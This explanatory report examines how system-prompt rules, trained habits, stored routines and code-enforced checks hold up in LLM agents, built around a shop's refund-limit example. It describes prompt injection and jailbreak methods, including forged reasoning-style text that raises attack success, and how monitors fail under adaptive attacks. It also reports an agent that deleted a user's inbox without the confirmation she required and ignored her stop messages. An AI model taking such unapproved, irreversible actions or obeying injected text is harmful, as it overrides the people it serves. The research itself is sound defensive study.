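# Trained habits, fixed routines and written instructions: which keeps a language-model agent's behaviour robust?

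## What do "habit" and "instruction" mean in a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions in a loop until it has finished a task. The model produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Businesses use such agents to answer customers, write software and search the web. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model controls how the work proceeds, which excludes simple chatbots.

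A shop might let its customer-service agent make small refunds on its own but require a manager's approval for refunds over, say, $100. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, a summary of OpenAI's guide, lists large refunds among the decisions an agent should pass to a person. The developer can write the rule down for the model to read, train the model until it follows the rule unprompted, save a refund procedure for the model to load when a customer wants money back, or program the payment function to reject larger sums. Some customers and outsiders will try to get around the rule, and the four methods may not hold up equally well.

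### Weights, context and the loop

A model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed during use. The context is the text that the surrounding program sends with each call. The model uses its weights to compute a probability P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) for every possible next token wᵢ (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Sumers, Yao and colleagues point out in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) that language models are stateless, which means that nothing carries over between calls. For the agent to "remember" an order number, the program has to send it again.

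The program divides the context into messages and gives each a role. OpenAI (2024) listed five roles in the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave: platform for OpenAI's own messages, developer (formerly "system") for the firm that builds the application, user, assistant for the model's output, and tool. The application, not the model, sets each message's role. The developer's opening message, which contains the task and its rules, is the system prompt. Companies also train models to prioritise instructions by role, which is known as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI calls this the Chain of Command in *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

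When a customer asks for a $180 refund on a coat, the program assembles the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, and calls the model. The output may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a function and fills in its arguments, here the order number and the amount. The model only produces text, so ordinary code parses the call, runs the function that issues the refund, and appends the result to the context as a tool message. The program then calls the model again with the longer context, and repeats this until the output contains a final answer or the run reaches a limit.

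### Knowing that and knowing how

Psychologists distinguish declarative memory, knowing that something is the case, from procedural memory, knowing how to do something. The evidence began with a patient known as H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories of events after surgeons removed large parts of his medial temporal lobes. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though each day he did not remember having done the task before.

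*Gestures make memories, but what kind?* examined the reverse pattern, comparing healthy people with patients who had impaired procedural memory but intact declarative memory. Both groups worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. When the healthy participants explained their solutions, their gestures reflected how they had moved the discs, and watching gestures in a video changed how they moved discs. The patients showed neither effect.

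According to *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, people can acquire declarative knowledge in a single trial, but retrieving it is slow, deliberate and fallible. They acquire procedural knowledge slowly and use it without intending to, and it shows only as a change in behaviour. In an agent, written instructions resemble declarative knowledge and trained habits resemble procedural knowledge. A developer can add a sentence to a system prompt in a minute, whereas training takes many examples and leaves no written rule to look up.

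H.M.'s case is less clear than the textbooks suggest, however. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task, and used them. His skill survived without any memory of practice, but he never had to do the task without instructions. Similarly, a trained agent normally runs with a system prompt, so its good behaviour may come partly from its training and partly from the prompt.

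### From production rules to agents

Production systems brought this distinction into computing. A production is a rule with a condition and an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat, which turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off. Researchers later built such rules into cognitive architectures, which are programs that simulate a mind with a fixed set of memory systems and processes. The best known are ACT-R, designed mainly to model human behaviour, and Soar, designed mainly to build capable artificial agents.

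Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, distinguishes declarative from procedural memory in these programs. A declarative item has no effect on behaviour until the program retrieves it into working memory, which holds the information currently in use. Retrieval needs a cue, returns one item at a time, and favours items that the program has used often or recently; an item with too little activation is not retrieved. A procedural rule does not need to be retrieved. The architecture compares the rule's condition directly with working memory and, if it selects the rule over competing ones, carries out its action. Models of human behaviour allow about 50 milliseconds for this step.

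Both architectures can turn declarative knowledge into procedure. ACT-R does this through production compilation, which merges two rules that fire in sequence and removes the retrieval between them. Suppose one rule is "if a customer wants a refund, recall the limit" and the next is "if the limit is $100 and the refund is higher, ask the manager". The compiled rule is "if a customer wants a refund above $100, ask the manager". It starts with a low utility score and displaces the original pair only after ACT-R has relearned it often enough. Soar's counterpart, chunking, can compress a longer stretch of reasoning, and Soar uses the new rule immediately. *Implementation Intention and Reminder Effects on Behavior Change*, which uses ACT-R to model people's health routines, treats compilation as the way new habits form.

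Compilation most clearly shows why a habit might resist interference, because the compiled rule has no retrieval step left to disturb. This also makes the rule hard to correct. If the shop lowers its limit to $50, changing the stored fact leaves the compiled rule at $100. *Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students* describes the same drawback in people in its account of the theory behind ACT-R. Once knowledge has reached this stage, people find it harder to attend to feedback along the way and to change strategy.

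Compilation may not be a good picture of training. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) criticises ACT-R for leaving out bottom-up learning, because ACT-R's rules derive only from knowledge that is already explicit. A neural network learns largely from the bottom up, by small adjustments over many examples, and it may not learn the rule the developer intended.

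Sumers and colleagues applied the older vocabulary to language models in their CoALA framework. They treat the model as a probabilistic production system that extends a prompt with a continuation, and the model's weights determine how likely each continuation is. CoALA gives an agent a working memory and three long-term memories, episodic (past experience), semantic (facts) and procedural. Procedural memory is implicit in the model's weights and explicit in the agent's code. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to procedural memory is riskier than letting it store facts or experiences, because a change to procedural memory can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

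*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) says CoALA has become the standard reference for agent memory, but faults it for storing lasting facts and passing experiences under the same rules. A more important weakness for this report is that CoALA puts weights and code in one category, although an attacker's text passes through the weights on every call and may never reach the code. CoALA also counts prompt templates as part of the agent's code, so it can class a sentence the model has to read as procedure.

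Later papers use these labels in different ways. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses "procedural memory" for skills, which are packaged procedures stored outside the model, and, unlike CoALA, classes the weights as semantic memory. *One STEP at a time* (Nguyen and Shareghi, 2024) keeps CoALA's scheme and compares semantic memory to a system prompt. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) stores procedures as graphs of goals and prerequisites. When a procedure is needed, the program converts the relevant part of the graph into plain language and inserts it into the context. Much of what agent papers call procedural memory is therefore text that the model reads, and in ACT-R's terms it behaves like a retrieved declarative item. Leung and colleagues acknowledge a range, from a graph that only advises the model to one that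 code uses to check every proposed action and reject any that are out of order.

### Four places for a rule

It is more useful to ask who can change a behaviour, and whether the model must read a rule to produce it, than to call it a "habit" or an "instruction", because those labels do not settle where the behaviour is stored.

| Where the behaviour lives | Who can change it | Must the model read the rule? | The refund rule in this form |
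|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer, by editing text | Yes, on every call | A sentence forbidding refunds above $100 without a manager's approval |
| Weights (trained habit) | Anyone able to train the model: its maker, or a customer with fine-tuning access | No | No sentence at all; the model has trained on many cases in which the agent asks a manager before refunding more than $100 |
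| Stored routine | Anyone able to write to the store: the developer, an outside author, in some systems the agent | Yes, once the program has loaded it | A saved procedure: find the order, compare the sum with $100, request approval if it is higher, then pay |
| Enforced routine | Anyone able to change the program | No | A payment function that rejects any call taking an order's refunds above $100 unless it finds a recorded approval |

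A model with a trained habit doesn't need to read the rule, but it still has to read the situation, because its weights produce the behaviour only when the context resembles the training cases. If a customer describes the payment in unfamiliar terms, the habit may not appear. A stored routine can also fail, one step earlier, because it has no effect unless it is loaded. Badhe and colleagues make loading on demand part of their definition of a skill, so they exclude the system prompt, which takes up space in the context on every turn.

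Under an enforced routine, the model can still request an action. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a developer marks a tool for cancelling orders as needing approval. The model can still decide to cancel an order, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the cancellation. The refund function could work the same way. If someone talked the model into a $500 refund, it would call the function, but the refund would wait for the manager's decision.

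Real systems mix these forms. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, with another language model playing the customer. Much as in the refund case, code enforces some of the rules, while others exist only in the written policy. If the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the function it called returns an error. The free baggage allowance, for example, depends on membership status and cabin class, but the booking function accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

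It also shows how far an agent can fall short of a written policy even when nobody is attacking it. GPT-4o, the strongest of the models tested in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues ran each shop task repeatedly, the estimated chance of eight successes in eight runs was about 25%. Current models are far stronger. The failures also include bad reasoning over the database as well as broken rules, so these figures do not measure obedience alone.

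According to Yao and colleagues, the score depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent told the customer, so an agent that skips a required confirmation can still pass. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a later study of the same benchmark in which the policy text goes word for word into the system prompt, describes the scoring less precisely, stating that any violation earns zero. Anyone testing the refund rule would also have to choose between checking whether the money moved and checking whether the agent asked first.

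### Attacks and how to count them

Two kinds of attack matter for such an agent. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a note attached to an order. Attackers' aims vary. In one example from OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, an agent that should return a summary instead sends out raw customer records. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its own rules, as when a customer keeps pressing the shop's agent until it pays out $500.

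Either attack can be static or adaptive. A static attack uses text that existed before the defence. An adaptive attacker keeps revising the text based on how the defended system responds. Results against static attacks are weak evidence of how a defence would perform against a determined attacker, because the developer may have built it to fit those texts.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. To interpret it, a reader needs to know whether it is measured per attempt or per task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A rate of 5% per attempt is therefore 64% per task for an attacker who can try twenty times, and an adaptive attacker, who learns from earlier attempts, may do better. Yao and colleagues draw the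 same distinction for ordinary reliability. Their measure pass^k is the chance that all of k trials succeed, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Pass^k is the relevant measure for a shop that wants its refund rule to hold every time, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

A low attack success rate is also easy to get by making the agent useless. An agent that never refunds anything cannot be talked into a wrong refund. Tests therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is refusing or abandoning legitimate requests because they resemble forbidden ones. In this example, the agent over-refuses if it turns away a customer with a valid $40 claim, or one whose $180 refund the manager has already approved.

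### The hypothesis

The claim under test is that behaviour encoded as a routine resists override better than behaviour stated as a rule. The argument for it is that a model must apply a stated rule anew on every call, in a context that may also contain an attacker's text. Once the rule is compiled into a routine, the behaviour no longer depends on reading it, so the attacker has no sentence to contradict or reinterpret.

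That reasoning doesn't fit all four locations, though. The model reads a stored routine as text, so the routine should be about as exposed as a system prompt, and perhaps more so if outsiders can write to the store. A trained habit needs no text, but it arises from the same weights that process the attacker's words. Only the enforced routine runs outside the model. If the hypothesis holds for code and fails for the other three, the protection comes from this separation rather than from habit.

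Direct tests are scarce, partly because the relevant research is split between two fields. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) observes that work on cognitive architectures rarely addresses security and that work on security rarely considers cognitive structure. No published experiment appears to have put one rule into all four forms and tested each against the same attacker. Such an experiment would use the same model and task throughout, let the attacker adapt to each version, and report attack success per task alongside over-refusal. The hypothesis would gain support if the trained and stored versions of the refund rule, as well as the coded one, failed under attack less often than the written sentence without refusing more customers who were owed refunds.

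## Why can an instruction in the system prompt be overridden?

The shop's refund rule reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the customer's messages and the tool results. The program puts tags (special marker tokens) around each part to show its role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that early users had no such tags and typed speaker labels into the prompt so that the model would continue with an answer instead of another question. Developers later replaced the typed labels with tags that the program inserts. The model gives text tagged as system text more authority only as far as its training has taught it to.

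The computation inside the model has no separate channel for the system prompt either. Language models pass information between positions in the text through units called attention heads. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the output of one head as

o = Σₜ αₜvₜ

where t runs over every token in the context, vₜ is a vector computed from token t, and αₜ is the weight the head gives that token. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so any extra weight on the customer's demand leaves less for everything else, including the shop's rule. In one failure that Zeng and colleagues examined, the weight fell mostly on the user's conflicting request, especially in the model's later layers.

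They then changed this balance to test whether the models' behaviour would change too. They found the heads in which the user's text contributed more to the next token than the system text did, scaled up the vectors of the system instruction and scaled down those of the conflicting one. The three older open models they tested, two versions of Llama 3.1 and one of Qwen2.5, had followed the system instruction in only 4% to 18% of conflicts. After the change, they followed it in 70% to 92%, with the same prompt. So in these models, the system instruction had mostly failed because the user's text outweighed it. Few teams could use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals and knowledge of which passages conflict.

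### The instruction hierarchy as a formula

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the instruction hierarchy formally. The order of priority is system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool. OpenAI reserves the system level for its own messages, so the shop's text sits at the developer level. With other providers the shop may write the system message itself. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that role i permits. Working down from the highest role:

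Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ is not empty

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each role can narrow the choice that the roles above it have left, but it can't reopen it.

Suppose the shop's refund rule is the only instruction above the customer's. B₁ then contains every response except those that pay out more than $100 without a manager's approval. A customer returning a $180 coat asks the agent to reply in Spanish. Some of the responses in B₁ are in Spanish, so the intersection is not empty, and B₂ contains the Spanish responses that follow the refund rule. One of them explains that a manager has to approve the refund.

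Now suppose the customer demands the $180 immediately, with no manager involved. Every response that meets this demand breaks the rule, so B₁ ∩ C₂ is empty and B₂ stays equal to B₁. The agent may ask the manager, explain the policy or decline, but it isn't allowed to pay. The same test applies to tool results, so an instruction in a note attached to the order to make an unapproved payment of $500 doesn't change the permitted set either.

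The formula is ambiguous when a customer asks for a reply in Spanish and an immediate payment in the same message. Read literally, it compares the role's whole set with B₁. No response fits both, so the request for Spanish is dropped along with the demand for money. Guo and colleagues explain in words that only the conflicting instructions should be dropped. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, make this explicit by comparing instructions one at a time. An instruction stays active unless it conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source, so the agent should reply in Spanish and refuse the immediate payment.

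The formula is a policy, and nothing in a running agent calculates the sets. Each Cᵢ is expressed only in ordinary sentences, which the model has to interpret on every call. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on this policy, they ran short programs to check whether each response obeyed the higher-ranked instruction, but no such program checks the shop's conversations. The shop gets a model that is less likely to give forbidden responses, and even the model trained this way followed the policy in about 94% of cases on average across 16 tests.

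Interpreting the messages is also harder than sorting them into instructions and data. Kariyappa and Suh describe an assistant whose system prompt forbids it to share project details with outsiders. An outsider emails to ask when the next product will come out. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the assistant only has to report the question. If the user wants the assistant to answer them, the question becomes a request, and answering it in full would break the rule. A filter that deleted every request from incoming text would therefore also delete material the user needs.

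### Three points of failure

The final response doesn't show why an agent broke the rule. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three causes by looking at the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In an identification failure, the agent omits or misstates the rule in its reasoning, as when it plans the coat refund without mentioning the $100 limit. In a conflict resolution failure, the agent mentions the limit but wrongly gives the customer's demand priority. In a response realisation failure, the agent concludes in its reasoning that a manager must approve the refund, but pays it anyway.

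To measure how common each failure is, they adapted IHEval, a benchmark in which a user message contradicts an earlier rule in the system message. They used 541 conflicts over the form of the answer, such as word counts and required words, and 1,860 over safety, such as keeping a secret. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the rule and the contradiction. A program checked whether each response kept the rule. When a response broke it, a language model read the reasoning and assigned the failure to one of the three causes.

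The main cause of failure varied with the model, the task and the length of the conversation. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke form rules mostly because it resolved the conflict wrongly. As the conversation grew, its reasoning more often left out the rule. Gemma-4-31B-IT shifted in the same direction but failed less often. On safety rules, Qwen's failures were mainly wrong resolutions, while most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were failures of realisation. In one such case, the system message contained a secret code and forbade the model to reveal it, and the user asked for the system instructions in another format. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but included it in the response.

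These diagnoses depend on the written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh treat as evidence rather than a reliable record of what the model computed. A rule that the reasoning never mentions could still have influenced the response. The distinction is still useful to a developer, because repeating the refund limit near the end of the context might help an agent that overlooks it, but there is less reason to expect it to help one whose reasoning already states the limit correctly.

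### Role confusion

To rank two instructions, a model has to identify where each came from. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer this largely from how a passage sounds and much less from its role tags. They call the resulting error role confusion, in which text that imitates a trusted role gains that role's authority.

Ye and colleagues measured it with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. To train them, they wrapped each of several passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags in turn. The words were identical in every version, so a probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to a real conversation and altered its tags. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation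 wrapped in user tags.

In the closest parallel to prompt injection, Ye and colleagues ran 200 conversations through four models, putting text written by users inside tool tags as if it had come from a web page. The probes still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

Ye and colleagues exploited this confusion by adding text to 313 harmful requests that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning and argued for compliance. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of such requests, either unmodified or under standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, success exceeded 80% on three of the models and ranged from 17% to 52% on the three GPT-5 models. The quality of the argument made little difference, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when another model rephrased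 the same arguments without the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

Ordinary prompt injections followed the same pattern. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, only the text around the command changed. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most like user text. Stating that the command came from the user could raise this score. In the shop, the agent might therefore give a note on an order more authority if the note claims to come from the manager, even if its author changes no tags.

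Zeng and colleagues found that the older Llama and Qwen models rarely preferred the system's instruction to the user's. When the user's message contained both instructions and attributed one to a chief executive, an expert or a majority, the models followed that one in 31% to 61% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because moving both instructions into one message changes more than their apparent authority. Still, it suggests that a plainly worded claim of rank can influence a model more than the instruction's actual place in the hierarchy.

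Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks, and that role boundaries don't exist in the models' internal representations. Their probes don't fully establish this, because a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in another form, and they tested only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. In their web-page test, standard injections succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against most models, but 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b. Recognition of familiar attacks could explain the low rates. In support of this explanation, adaptive attackers often approach 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests.

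Recognising attacks can also cause over-refusal, for instance if an agent learns to distrust any mention of a manager's approval.

### How often models keep to the rule

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), by Norman Mu and colleagues, is an earlier measurement, which Kariyappa and Suh class with tests that score only the final behaviour. Guo and colleagues report how GPT-5-Mini did on several academic tests before they trained it further. On Tensor Trust, which is built from an online prompt-injection game, the model resisted the user in 86% of cases when the protected instruction was in the system message and in 76% when it was in the developer message. A rule's place in the hierarchy can therefore affect how reliably the model follows it, even when both places outrank the user.

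*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It comes from HiddenLayer, an AI security company with a commercial interest in such weaknesses. The benchmark contains 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, and 1,824 between a user and text returned by a tool. The conflicts cover seven kinds of requirement, including answer format, factual accuracy, disclosure of information and permitted tool use. McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations five times each. Programs scored the responses, with language-model judges for requirements that programs couldn't check. The judges agreed with human labels on all 300 responses in a validation sample.

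On average, models obeyed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of conflicts and the user over a tool in 69.6%. Averaged over both kinds of conflict, GPT 5.4 scored highest (97.8%) and Qwen 3 235B-A22B lowest (32.9%). The table shows how much one model's two scores can differ, and the results for tool conflicts when the system prompt included a detailed warning about injected instructions.

| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool | User over tool, no warning | User over tool, detailed warning |
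|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mean of 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

The refund limit most resembles the benchmark's restrictions on a tool's arguments, since the agent may call the refund function but only up to a set amount. On average, models kept to such restrictions in 91.5% of conflicts with users, and GPT 5.4 did so every time. When the system prompt prohibited all tool calls, models obeyed it in only 53.2% of conflicts. Models followed the rule slightly less often on average when the user described a goal that happened to require breaking it (83.1%) than when the user asked for the violation outright (85.8%).

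McCauley and colleagues also checked whether models scored well merely by refusing. In tests with no conflict, average success was above 96% for both kinds of requirement. A judge also assessed 10,000 responses in which models had resisted a tool's instruction, and found that 79% fully completed the user's task and another 17% substantially completed it.

Even a perfect score on these tests is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attacks are fixed and the user speaks only once in each test, whereas a customer who wants $180 can argue for an hour. The scores are most reliable as evidence that a model is vulnerable. A model that obeys a tool over its user in 95% of fixed tests is unsuitable for reading strangers' messages, even if attackers never adapt.

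### Losing a rule without an attacker

A rule can also fail because the conversation gets longer. In another experiment by Kariyappa and Suh, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the user's last message asked it to rewrite its previous answer in French. The user had no hostile purpose. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when there was one harmless exchange between the two instructions, and in none when there were eight.

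When Kariyappa and Suh asked the model directly whether the last message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, or whether its own answer had violated one, it almost always answered correctly. The rule was still in the context, and the model could use it to answer questions about the conflict, but the model had stopped following it in its responses.

Ye and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why instructions in long system prompts can be overridden. Their probes assigned later tokens in the context a lower probability of being system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. If the model treats the text as the probes classify it, a refund limit at the bottom of ten pages of policy has less authority than one at the top.

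A rule can also disappear from the context. A model accepts only a limited amount of text, so many agents use compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter summary. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenClaw, an agent used by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had deleted her inbox although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. In February 2026, Yue said she believed that compaction had removed her instruction.

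Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she said the agent lost the instruction at that point, in an explanation that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. The agent kept going after she sent several messages telling it to stop, and she had to end its processes at the computer.

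The cause is less certain than Yue's explanation suggests. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's reply when she later asked whether it remembered the rule: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The rule may have survived compaction, but her question had just restated it, so the model could have given the same reply without any trace of the original. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports another possible cause that Yue mentioned. She had deleted every standing instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

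The lost rule was also a chat message, not part of a system prompt. A program can resend the full system prompt on every call and summarise only the conversation, which protects a rule placed there from compaction but not from fading. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the contents of the agent's memory file also survive compaction. The agent wrote Yue's rule into that file after the incident, so the rule should remain available, but the model still has to read it and act on it.

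### The case for prompts

Despite these weaknesses, developers have good reasons to keep written rules. Anyone at the shop can read a rule to see what the agent should do, and an edit takes effect on the next call. The rule can also be specific to one business. A model's maker can train it to respect refund limits in general, but can't know that this shop's limit is $100, or that the limit doubles in January.

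Better wording can make a rule much harder to override. McCauley and colleagues compared three versions of the same system rules on 99 shared scenarios. Plainly stated rules held in 78.3% of conflicts. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rules raised this to 93.2%. A stricter version, which also prescribed the exact refusal, scored 85.0%, partly because a response failed if it kept the rule but used the wrong words. Adding requirements may therefore give the model more ways to fail.

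The older models that Zeng and colleagues tested gained much less. Even with an added sentence telling them they must always follow the constraint, their compliance was between 9% and 32%. The two experiments used different models, tasks and wording, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. The table above gives a better reason for caution because it holds the wording constant. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite resisted tool instructions about equally often. The same detailed warning raised Grok's resistance rate to 88.9% but Nova's only to 35.2%.

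Developers can also use the model's ability to recognise a conflict when asked about it directly. Kariyappa and Suh tested one monitor that checks incoming messages while the main model is already working, and another that reviews the draft response before the user sees it. Both monitors use the same model but give it a narrower question. Reviewing drafts reduced violations of form rules by 81% to 99% across three models, but increased median response time by 48%. Checking incoming messages increased response time by 17%, but it can't catch cases where the model reasons correctly and then doesn't act accordingly.

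The monitors also have limits. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6's monitor often accepted refusals that quoted the phrase they were meant to protect. For GPT-5.3, monitoring cut failures by at most 86% under fixed attacks and 45% under adaptive ones. Such a monitor is another model call governed by a written instruction, and its input includes the attacker's text.

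## Does a model that can state a rule also act on it?

A model can work out or state the right action and then take a different one, as in Kariyappa and Suh's response realisation failures. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. Because of it, an agent can break the refund rule even when nobody is attacking. A shop might check that its agent can explain the $100 limit and wrongly conclude that the agent will keep to it.

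### The knowing-doing gap

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between stating a rule and acting on it with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in the study of decisions. The agent faces several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own hidden average, and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It has to press unfamiliar buttons to learn what they give, but each of those presses may earn less than pressing a button it already knows.

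An algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) handles this trade-off by giving each button a score. In its usual form, the score of button a is

UCB(a) = x̄ₐ + c√(ln t / nₐ)

where x̄ₐ is the button's average reward so far, nₐ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, t is the total number of presses and c is a constant. The second term is large for buttons the agent has rarely pressed, so the algorithm keeps returning to them until it has enough evidence.

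Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, the model's calculation put the right button first 87% of the time. Even when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it made the "greedy" choice, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.)

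This looks like a habit overriding an instruction, and a related test supports this interpretation. When one action appeared many times in the record of past presses, the smaller Gemma 2 2B chose it up to 96% of the time, whatever its reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from pretraining, where a model learns to continue patterns in text. The 27B model largely lacked this bias, choosing the frequent action 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

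They then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that reasoning and actions that earned more reward become more likely. Both models came closer to the reward that the best possible play would earn. The 2B model tried more of the buttons, and when the record contained few repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%. It still explored too little, but an extra reward for untried buttons during training raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

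Schmied and colleagues measured the gap in the 27B model but trained the smaller ones, so their results show more clearly that training improves decisions than that it narrows the gap. *PaperGuide* (2026) makes a direct comparison, using a three-button version of the test on a 7B model trained to read research papers. When its reasoning was correct, the trained model chose the correct action 50.3% of the time, against 41.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B without that training. But the trained model reasoned correctly in only 16.5% of steps and Qwen in 13.7%, so the comparison covers a small part of their behaviour.

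In the original experiment, pressing every button once at the start of each game brought Gemma 2 27B close to the UCB algorithm's performance. Training on 32,000 games played by the algorithm also let a model match it, whether or not the examples included written reasoning. A model trained without the reasoning never had to state the rule, but it followed the rule better than the larger model that could write it out.

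Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and newer models that reason before acting can do much better. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared whether models judged that a task needed an external tool with whether they called one. Its measure is the share of cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that all required a tool, the measure was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first.

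Reasoning doesn't always close the gap between knowing and acting, though. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found this gap to be the main source of error for every strong system on a full agent benchmark, including a reasoning model. Some systems failed to combine facts they had read correctly, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next sub-goal. On household tasks in a text simulation, one fast model read its situation almost perfectly, yet also giving it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points. Giving it more facts about the situation didn't produce the same gain.

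Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, reached a similar result in grid worlds described in text. They questioned the agents and read their internal activations, and found that information relevant to the task was often more reliable there than in the agents' behaviour. They caution that such measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. The practical lesson for the shop is to test the agent by giving it refunds to process, because its ability to recite the policy is weak evidence of what it will do.

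### Rules learned during a conversation

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can pick up a routine during a conversation and then follow it without reminders. It has 300 short items, 100 for each of three effects that psychologists count as implicit memory, meaning memory that shows in behaviour without deliberate recall.

The procedural items give the model an unfamiliar rule and one to three examples. One rule defines an operator as a Ω b = 2a + b², and another makes a function take a file's destination before its source, the reverse of the usual order. Ten to fifteen related but misleading exchanges follow. The model then gets a new task where the rule applies, with no reminder, and only its first attempt counts. If the task is 3 Ω 2, the correct answer is 10.

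In the conditioning items, four exchanges pair a cue with a result, such as a tool that keeps failing. After two unrelated exchanges the cue returns, and the model passes if its first action shows it learned from the earlier results. In the priming items, the model reads a vivid paragraph about, say, the deep sea and later invents a product name. A control run starts with a dull technical paragraph instead, and another language model scores how much of the theme carried over.

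Qin and colleagues ran 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Procedural | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 47.3 | 45.4 | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.7 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 43.5 |

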